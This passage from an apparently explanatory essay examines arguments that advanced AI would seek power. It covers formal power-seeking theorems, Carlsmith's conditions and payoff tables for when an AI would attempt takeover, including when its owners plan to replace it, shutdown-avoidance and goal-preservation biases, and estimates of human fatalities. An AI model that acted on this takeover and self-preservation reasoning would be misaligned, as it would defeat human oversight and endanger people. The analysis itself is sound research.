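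Defenders of the thesis sometimes reply that acquiring resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for people. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides would be small is assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. This seems only half right, because although how much an agent minds spending a week on something depends on its desires, its chance of failing depends largely on its ability.

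Premise 3 of the five-premise argument is only that resources and survival are useful. The claim that an AI would pursue them to a catastrophic degree is close to premise 4, and their usefulness isn't enough to support it. However, Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that systems with problematic goals would by default have incentives to seek power.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

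Several researchers have tried to count the goals that resources and survival help with. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning. The world consists of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and it collects the reward attached to the state it is in. Future rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the highest expected total. The paper uses optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

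Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states, A, B or C. The agent cares only about the long run, so it heads for whichever of these four end states has the highest reward.

If the four rewards are 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, so staying on is best in the other 18, or three times in four. Any four different numbers would give the same result.

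This is roughly what Turner and colleagues mean by "most reward functions". They take a reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the rearrangements favour each action. They prove that if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as the second. In the example, staying on and settling in A has the same structure as shutting down, but staying on also leaves B and C available.

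The original theorem guarantees only that staying on is optimal for at least half the rearrangements in a toy world much like this one. In a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the figure to at least three quarters. They suggest that in Pac-Man, where a living player can reach many states, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

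The agent's patience matters too. Suppose that staying on means first walking through a corridor, which has its own reward. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about its next reward, so it ignores the three states beyond the corridor and is equally likely to prefer the corridor or shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

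Here R(s) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy would collect starting from *s*. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Power here measures how well an agent could expect to do on average across many goals. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the best of *k* rewards averages k/(k + 1). An agent that has shut down has one future, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can still choose among A, B and C has a power of 3/4. An agent alone on a desert island could have plenty of power in this sense, because it doesn't mean power over anybody.

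### Nine ways of doing nothing

Thorstad objects that a designer could make the same count favour idleness by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless idle states. The agent can move between these states, doing something like counting sheep in each, but it can never leave the network.

If Dreamland has nine states, the agent now has twelve places to settle, and the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of them. Idling is best nine times in twelve, and working in A, B or C is best the other three. By Turner and colleagues' measure, an agent entering Dreamland has a power of 9/10, compared with 3/4 for an agent choosing among A, B and C.

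Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive options. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the danger by providing a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine idle states are nearly the same and value them alike. If all nine share a single reward, idling is best one time in four, just as shutdown was. But if the number of idle states doesn't affect what the agent prefers, we have no reason to expect the number of active states to affect it either.

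The objection shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. A defender could still say that some divisions are better than others. Goals about paperclips, chess or cancer concern things outside the machine, so different ways of counting sheep are equally useless for them, while the differences between A, B and C might matter. This is a reasonable defence of the conclusion, but it relies on an assumption about what goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

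### Trained goals aren't shuffled goals

Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranging an agent's goals tells us little about the agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would be a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to becoming one.

Adding more crimes doesn't change this. Suppose Thorstad could help the lady, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the numbers, 18 make some crime the best choice. That is three quarters, as in the shutdown example, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. People don't get random values from their upbringing, and Thorstad argues that AIs don't get random values from training either. A superintelligence's moral learning could be far from perfect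 and still lead it to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

This objection is a very strong reason not to treat the count as a forecast. But it doesn't show that training will produce good goals, and if training leaves part of a system's goals undetermined, counting may still be relevant to that part.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to show this. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent in a video game called CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

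Krakovna and Kramar rearrange only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training, because training can't directly test those rewards. They imagine an agent in a new situation where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to other states. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Some of the other states are *recurrent*, which means the agent can keep returning to them and collect the reward each time.

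Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can reach a recurrent state at the next step and stay there. Its visits are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the reward for one visit. If shutdown gives a reward of 50 and each visit gives 2, staying on is worth 20, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 2 and staying on is worth 500, so the agent stays on. The swap changes nothing that happened in training, so both goals fit the training equally well.

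If there are *n* suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown can be matched with *n* corresponding goals that favour staying on. Staying on is therefore best for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is 75% if *n* is 3 and 99% if *n* is 99.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent must learn a goal, and training must in effect pick that goal at random from the compatible set. Rewards can't be negative, because if every further step brought a penalty, stopping early would look much better. The agent must be patient, the numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the new situation must be so different that the agent can't reach any state from training.

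The assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random is the weakest. Countless strange goals would have fitted the CoinRun agent's training equally well, such as running in circles whenever the coin is in the middle of the level, but the agent learned something simple and close to what the researchers wanted. This suggests that a system's behaviour in a new situation depends on how training tends to generalise, which a count of compatible goals leaves out. It doesn't prove that such systems are safe, since the agent still pursued the wrong thing.

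### From shutdown to resources

Avoiding shutdown is also much less extreme than taking over. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of any others around them, but in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds no detailed argument that this follows from their theorem. An agent could want to keep its options open, but not strongly enough to cause a catastrophe.

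Thorstad's paper also covers an earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, that deals with resources directly. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of the regions' utilities, each of which depends on that region's state. At every step, the agent distributes resources among the regions, and what it spends in a region may yield new resources. Roughly, Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain any region if the resources would bring more utility elsewhere.

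People who lived in a region of the first kind would have no protection. But this result follows from the model's assumption that the agent is indifferent to them. Thorstad objects that the model therefore adds little to the familiar point that an agent will give up what it values less for what it values more.

Thorstad also complains that this line of work treats AI as both very wise and very foolish. The imagined agents are clever enough to defeat humanity, but researchers model them with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate for describing human thought. This objection seems less serious than the others, because Turner and colleagues' theorem is about which actions are best for a given goal, and that doesn't depend on how an agent works them out.

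### Power as a larger choice of lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the idea with fewer assumptions. Tarsney's agents follow a path through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, rather than collecting rewards at each step. They may value the outcomes in any way.

A *lottery* here is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as a 50% chance of X, 30% of Y and 20% of Z. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of available lotteries, and its later choices determine which one it gets. Tarsney defines power as having a larger set of available lotteries, and proves different results for different meanings of "larger".

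The results apply to a *random agent*, an expected-utility maximiser whose final goals nobody knows. Every rearrangement of its utilities is as likely as every other, no set of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes. When two options are equally good, it chooses between them at random.

According to Tarsney's first proposition, if one option offers everything another does and something more, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. Suppose the left door lets the agent choose X or Y, and the right door lets it choose X, Y or Z. Ignoring ties, Z is its favourite one time in three, and it then goes right. Otherwise both doors offer its favourite, and it goes right half the time. The total probability of going right is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

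The second proposition covers sets that are larger in every direction, so that an agent can do a little better whatever it wants. Suppose the left door lets the agent give any one of the three outcomes a 50% chance and each of the others 25%. The right door lets it give any one outcome 60% and each of the others 20%. The random agent then goes right with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might work like this, though only roughly, since no resource helps with everything.

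Such an agent would also give something up or run a risk to get the larger set. Suppose it values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. Going left is worth 0.5. Going right is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.6 if it carries a probability *p* of ending with nothing, so the agent goes right whenever *p* is below one sixth.

In the third proposition, one set is larger than another only after relabelling the outcomes. The random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always more likely. In Tarsney's example, option U gives a 1/2 chance of X, 1/3 of Y and 1/6 of Z. Option D offers a choice between two lotteries. One gives a 1/3 chance of X and 1/2 of Y, the other gives 1/6 of X and 2/3 of Y, and both give 1/6 of Z. Although D offers more lotteries, the random agent is equally likely to choose U or D, because it chooses U if it prefers X to Y and D if it prefers Y to X. An agent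 that prefers Y would choose D even if it offered only one of the lotteries, so adding the other doesn't make D more likely to be chosen.

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is useful, but so is anything useful that comes at no cost, even birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that the first two propositions are elementary, but thinks they explain why more specific things are useful. For example, a destroyed agent has only the lottery that follows from its doing nothing, while a surviving agent can get that lottery by doing nothing and has others to choose from. Free information likewise never reduces an agent's choices, because the agent can always ignore it.

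The trouble is that real options seldom contain one another. Taking a job in one city usually means turning down a job in another.

### When power can't be ranked

Tarsney also proves that no way of ranking every pair of options by power reliably predicts what a random agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get one of the other nine at random. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 3/12 chance, leaving each of the others at 1/12. Which option is better depends on whether the agent cares more about avoiding one outcome or making another more likely.

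| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent will choose to rule an outcome out because it only wants to avoid its one bad outcome. The hard-to-please agent will do the opposite because it wants the best chance of getting its one good outcome. What most random agents choose therefore depends on which kind is more common, and someone who knew nothing about their goals couldn't say which option gives more power in any sense that predicts behaviour.

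An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a chance at *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for a maximiser, whether its goals are easy or hard to satisfy. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most maximisers would accept considerable losses or risks to get it, unless they could already expect to do very well without it.

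Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world with many strong rivals, where reaching for power is risky and closes off other good options. So premise 3 is most informative about agents that already meet premise 5, meaning they could get their way even if people tried to stop them. For weaker agents, much depends on their goals and their alternatives.

Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and is unsure how strong the overall argument for danger is. An AI might be averse to seeking power, and so might not take it even when doing so would serve its other goals. But someone who knew nothing about the AI would have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

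Having power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to take it from anyone else. If some friends are ordering a pizza and would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. But once they want different pizzas and stop deferring to each other, one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it.

### What random desires favour

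Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if her desires were a random sample from all possible desires. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Gallow lets Sia care about anything, including how she gets her results. For example, she might want to calculate digits of π and dislike pausing to disempower humanity. Two different choices then never lead to exactly the same outcome, because the choice is part of the outcome.

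If an agent's desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either option in a single decision between two, even if one is death. Tarsney assumes that surviving and doing nothing gives an agent the same probabilities of each outcome as dying, so survival can only add to its choices. Gallow doesn't assume this, and Sia, Gallow's hypothetical agent with random desires, is as likely to prefer being dead to being alive and idle as the reverse.

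Gallow does find three biases. One is toward options that leave less to chance, and it appears only when there are at least three options. Suppose Sia's desire for each possible world is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The expected utility of an option then varies from one set of random desires to another in proportion to

√(Σ p²)

where each *p* is the probability that the option leads to a particular world. An option with one certain result scores 1. An option that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds scores √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5, because good and bad worlds tend to cancel out. The certain option is therefore more often the best one available, and also more often the worst. The effect can be mild. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, the chances that Sia picks them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

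An agent with random desires also tends to favour keeping them. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. The three possible results are *a* with her new desires, *a* with her old ones and *b* with her old ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she has a two-in-three chance of keeping her desires. Gallow regards keeping one's desires as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

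The remaining bias is toward options that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose one of three prizes tomorrow. Today's prize is her favourite of the four one time in four, so she waits three times in four. The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown example.

Sia is drawn to the possibility of further choices, even at the risk of her life. In many situations this would go together with a desire to survive, since the dead make no choices. But suppose she can either take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, and so on. Random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

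Gallow's list of biases doesn't include power over other people, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Getting rid of humanity could leave Sia with fewer choices, because people's decisions keep forcing her to make new choices. It could also leave more to chance, because the plan would depend on how people fought back. Making herself more intelligent is also unpredictable, because she can't know what her more intelligent self will choose. Even when there is a bias toward an option, that doesn't make the option likely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

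These findings count against the idea that rationality alone pushes an agent toward conquest, but they don't show that random desires are safe. Gallow also proves that in a single decision with *n* options, Sia has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of picking any given option. If she had three options and one was a disaster for people, the chance that she would choose it would be at least a quarter. With many more options, the guaranteed minimum becomes tiny but never zero.

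Gallow's assumptions are also less favourable to premise 3 than the usual examples are. Most sets of random desires have no pattern. Sia might love one history of the world and hate another that differs only in the order in which she pressed two buttons, and more steel or computing power wouldn't systematically help with desires like that. But people build AI systems to get results. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible, however they came about, would nearly always have a use for more steel, though one that only wanted to deliver milk would not.

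Premise 3 is therefore most plausible when a goal is about results in the world and more resources would always advance it a little further. Even then, the arguments show only that resources are worth having. An agent could get them by trading with people or by robbing them, and its choice would depend on what it would have to give up or risk with each method and on whether its goal gives any weight to those people.

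## Whether a system that wants resources would harm people

A superintelligence could get resources with or without harming people. If it wanted steel, it could buy it, make it from iron ore mined in a desert, or take apart a city for it. The fourth premise of the danger argument is that it would pursue resources and survival far enough to harm people, and the fifth is that people couldn't stop it.

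### Two routes from indifference to harm

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives two reasons why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would kill them. One is that people need things the AI could use. For example, it could burn plants and animals for energy to pursue its goals slightly faster. Soares guesses from memory that burning the living things on a square metre of the Earth's surface would release about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls there in a day.

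A perfect solar panel would collect that much energy in only ten days. But an indifferent AI could use both the panel and the forest, so it would have reason to harvest the forest if that yielded more energy than it took. It could also kill people without touching them, because Earth would freeze if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

The other reason is that people might interfere by building a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them closely enough to catch every attempt. In the discussion under the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that running the guards would take little energy compared with keeping the person alive. An AI with no reason to spare people will do whatever is easier, but Shulman's objection matters if the AI has even a weak reason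 to spare them.

People would threaten the AI most while it is still weak enough for them to hurt it. Once it is stronger, they would threaten it less, but it would be better able to use the resources they need to live.

### Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue

In an essay from 2025, Carlsmith sets out what it would take for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that its developers didn't intend. The conditions fall into three groups:

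- Agency: the AI can make plans and compare them, its plans actually drive its behaviour, it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it considers going rogue in the first place.
- Motivation: it cares about some result in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- Incentive: all things considered, going rogue looks better to it than its best alternative.

An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to break into other computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith still expects companies to build AIs that roughly meet the first two conditions, because a good artificial employee would meet them. Helping a company grow over five years takes planning and some patience.

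It is much less clear whether AIs would meet the incentive condition, which Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk have often neglected. An AI doesn't meet the condition just because power would help with one of its goals. Thorstad similarly argues that a useful thing may not be worth pursuing.

Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would have to move abroad and live under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. A simple formula combines these considerations:

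value of trying = p × (value of success − cost of the path) + (1 − p) × value of failure

Here *p* is the chance of success, and the "cost of the path" is how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do to succeed. The agent tries if the result is higher than the value of not trying. In the comparison below, success is worth 1 to an AI and failure is worth 0.

| Situation | Chance of success | Cost of the path | Value of trying | Value of not trying | Does it try? |
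| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy takeover | 99.99% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 | yes |
| Risky takeover | 50% | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.90 | no |
| Risky takeover, but its owners are about to replace it | 50% | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.10 | yes |
| Easy takeover, but it strongly dislikes the methods | 99.99% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | no |

The AI has the same goals in the first two rows, but with these numbers it tries to take over only when its chance of success is above about 92%. In the third row it has little to lose, so even a risky attempt is worthwhile. Developers can therefore make an AI safer by changing its options as well as its goals. They can make a takeover less likely to succeed, or make the AI better off without one.

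The fourth row is encouraging because the AI holds back even though it is almost sure to succeed. But an AI that can take over easily can probably do it in many ways. If it dislikes killing, it might persuade people to hand over control instead. Once it finds a method whose downside is 0.02 rather than 0.20, the first row applies again.

If takeover is easy enough and the AI has enough methods to choose from, the risk of failure and the AI's dislike of particular methods do little to deter it. A maximiser would then attempt takeover if it expected to do even slightly better by ruling the world than by pursuing its best alternative. This fits Tarsney's finding that near-absolute power attracts most maximisers. Carlsmith observes that much of the classic literature assumes something close to this case, in which an AI has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in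 technology and other resources large enough to take over the world completely.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved extremely fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious. By the time it arrived, slightly weaker AIs would have improved computer security and might be watching the superintelligence, and other companies might have AIs nearly as capable.

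People would then depend on those other AIs. The AIs guarding a superintelligence might cooperate with it, or each might stop following instructions for its own reasons. Carlsmith thinks people are on course to build AIs that will be able to disempower humanity, alone or together, unless people succeed in restricting what AIs can do. Nobody can test this forecast directly yet. But it means the fifth premise could be true of AIs as a group even if no single AI could take over by itself.

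### A hole in the solar collectors

Some people who favour rapid AI development argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many resources. Yudkowsky (2024) replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* by calculating how much sunlight Earth would need.

Imagine a sphere around the Sun with a radius equal to Earth's distance from it, *d*. Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area πR², while the whole sphere has an area of 4πd². The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is therefore

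πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If superintelligences surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a hole for Earth would cost them that share of their income. For Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, the same share would be about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he is rich.

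Readers objected that Arnault gives money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. Another thought Arnault would probably spend $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. A third pointed out that people would only be asking to keep something they already had.

Yudkowsky answered that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted to, but being rich doesn't make him want to. He said the comparison was never about Arnault's generosity. Even if Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 purchases, it would run out after about two billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible purchases.

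This seems right as a reply to the argument from size. An indifferent AI would not leave the hole, because it would then have slightly less energy for everything else. But the calculation also shows how little energy an AI would give up if it had a reason to leave the hole.

An unambitious AI might be content with a few gigawatts, but Yudkowsky doubts that this would help for long. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Developers would keep replacing unambitious systems, and one ambitious superintelligence could be enough to take the sunlight. However, it would have to overcome the other AIs, which might also want some of that sunlight.

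### Trading with a stronger partner

People might offer to pay for their sunlight. The economic principle of *comparative advantage*, associated with David Ricardo, is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours for each of these jobs.

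| | Hours worked in Freedonia | Hours worked in Sylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without trade, each makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns | 18 + 8 = 26 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| With trade, Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, and Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs | 9 + 16 = 25 | 45 |

Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. The trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

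In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply the same reasoning to an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own computers better than people could, but steering repair robots would take computing time away from the search for primes. It might do better to have people make the repairs in exchange for a vaccine formula, which it could produce using few resources. Doing its own repairs would mean giving up more primes as it became better at finding them.

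Whether people could keep such jobs depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips can hire people without giving up much, because people don't need chips to live. But if it is short of energy, feeding and housing its workers uses energy it needs for itself. In that case, Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic depends on both countries continuing to exist. If invading Sylvania took Freedonia one hour of work and the seized land saved it three, Freedonia would gain two hours by invading but only one by trading. When cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate, and their owners sent some of them to glue factories. Europeans who reached the Americas did not always find it more profitable to trade with the people there than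 to take their land.

A superintelligence would have reason to keep people as trading partners only if they could use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what it wanted than it could produce with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could. Soares adds that the AI could take people apart and use their atoms to build a better trading partner, or a machine that needed no payment.

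Comparative advantage gives the stronger party a reason to trade with people rather than ignore them, but the stronger party might still do better by robbing them, depending on how much it would gain and lose from the robbery.

### Whether legal rights would make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that the law could change this calculation for AIs with "moderate power", meaning those that would have some chance of defeating humanity but could also lose.

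Companies currently own the AIs they make. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and the law lets it delete the first. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to attack it before it can. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma. If each side leaves the other alone, both get 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening to punish the AI would hardly deter it, because it already expects its owners to shut it down.

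"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine in return for some computing time. If each side gains 3 from every bargain, then 1,667 bargains bring each side 5,001, more than the attack would bring.

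The calculation gives future bargains full weight. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting them would in general only increase the number needed. With these payoffs, that is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per bargain. If each bargain counts for 0.1% less than the one before it, for example, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the payoff from attacking. A small chance in each round that the other side will attack has much the same effect as a discount.

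Both sides must also expect peace. Suppose a long series of bargains would be worth 6,000 to the AI, and the AI thinks people will keep the peace with probability *q*. Trading is then worth 6,000*q* to it, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is one half, so an AI that thought people would probably attack would attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome. They think legal rights would help partly by showing AIs that people intended to cooperate.

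They also consider a war that either side is equally likely to win and that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. If the AI instead has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, the AI can expect 0.99 × 99%, or about 98%, and people can expect about 1%. Peace would leave only 1% more to divide. As victory becomes more certain and less destructive, the AI has less reason to offer people anything.

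Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win with almost no risk or loss. If the first AIs that people considered for legal rights were that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They argue that only an extraordinarily powerful AI could do this, since it would have to win before people could destroy the resources it wanted. They admit that a moderately powerful AI could use its rights to grow rich and become that powerful. To reduce this risk, they would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private.

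They support the proposal with research on trade between countries and communities. One review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This is some evidence that trade makes fighting less attractive, but the studies looked at groups of people who could not easily replace one another.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill also recommends paying AIs for their work, creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them, and training them to be very averse to risk. Suppose a risk-averse AI values a share *s* of the world's resources at √s. A guaranteed 1% is worth 0.1 to it and a 5% chance of getting everything is worth 0.05, so it accepts the 1%. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would take the gamble. But even the risk-averse AI would prefer a 99.99% chance of getting everything,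 which is worth 0.9999 to it. Risk aversion, like legal rights, therefore protects people only while a takeover is likely enough to fail.

### How little concern might be enough

In a reply to Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that even an AI that could easily take everything might spare people if it cared about them slightly. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, because keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month.

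If the gain is that small, even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than that on many things, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought an AI could plausibly end up caring about people a little, because training is messy and AIs learn a lot about people.

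Soares agreed that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like people, but expected it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. In the same way, humans who set out to preserve nature might also change it to end the suffering of wild animals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point and calls care for people "in the right way" a narrow target.

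An AI might also spare people in the hope of a reward. It could one day meet an alien civilisation that would give it resources in exchange for having them alive, or it could suspect that its victory was a simulation set up to see how it would treat the people it had defeated. Suppose it saw a one-in-a-million chance of receiving an extra hundredth of its resources for sparing them. The expected reward would be 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ of its resources, ten times what it would give up if sparing them took one billionth. But somebody would have to want these particular people alive, and kind aliens might be just as happy with some other population.

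Christiano nevertheless put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than to 1%. He thought pure indifference was a less likely cause than war between AIs, in which an AI that paused for even a few days to protect people might lose. A fairly weak AI might also kill people because it could not defeat them any other way.

Ryan Greenblatt makes more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that sparing people would probably require AIs to give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He sees about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, be in a race with other AIs, or never get around to such a minor task.

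Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a roughly 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. After adding other dangers, including deaths during the takeover itself, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. These figures are guesses, as he acknowledges, and one reader put the chance that AIs would care even a little at 10–15% at most. Still, Greenblatt's reasoning is a serious challenge to MIRI's expectation of extinction.

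### Tiny gains and tiny concerns

Yudkowsky and Christiano both assume that very small differences can determine what an AI does. Suppose an AI's utility is the share of all resources it can devote to its main goal, plus a bonus *w* if people survive, and that keeping them alive takes one billionth of all resources. If it lets them die, it gains 10⁻⁹ and loses *w*. The AI follows the same rule that makes the paperclip agent check its count again, so it lets people die if *w* is zero and keeps them alive if *w* is two billionths.

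If a maximiser acts on any net gain, however small, people's survival therefore depends on whether *w* is larger than what the AI would lose by sparing them, so that premise alone doesn't favour either outcome. A strictly indifferent AI has a *w* of exactly zero, and the fourth premise looks sound for it as long as a takeover is easy and people have nothing it needs. But assuming that an AI wouldn't care about people very much is a much weaker assumption than assuming it wouldn't care at all, and only the second guarantees that it would take the last billionth.

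However, an AI that cares slightly about people might not give up a billionth of everything to spare them. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy, with around 100 billion stars. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. Killing all eight billion people would lose it as much utility as it would gain from eight million stars. It would give up fewer stars than that to spare everyone, but it would not give up a galaxy unless it valued each person at more than 12 stars.

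Christiano's comparison with human spending is less convincing for an AI that values its billionth galaxy as highly as its first. People who already have most of what they want hardly notice giving away $100, but this AI would care about losing any galaxy, however many it had. Slight concern is more likely to be enough to protect people if the AI values each additional resource less than the last, or if it has many separate goals and always sets something aside for each.

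Unlikely dangers can also cancel out unlikely rewards. If the AI saw a one-in-a-million chance that surviving people would build a rival and take a hundredth of its resources, the expected loss would equal the expected reward in the earlier example. It could reduce that loss with Shulman's guards, which would be worth the resources they used if it had any reason to keep people alive. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would weigh such remote possibilities, so it would be rash to conclude from them that people would be either safe or doomed.

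If the AI did spare people, the same attention to small savings would affect how they lived. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive could house them in shelters and use the rest of the sunlight, even if heat from its factories boiled the oceans.

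## What AI agents have done to complete assigned tasks

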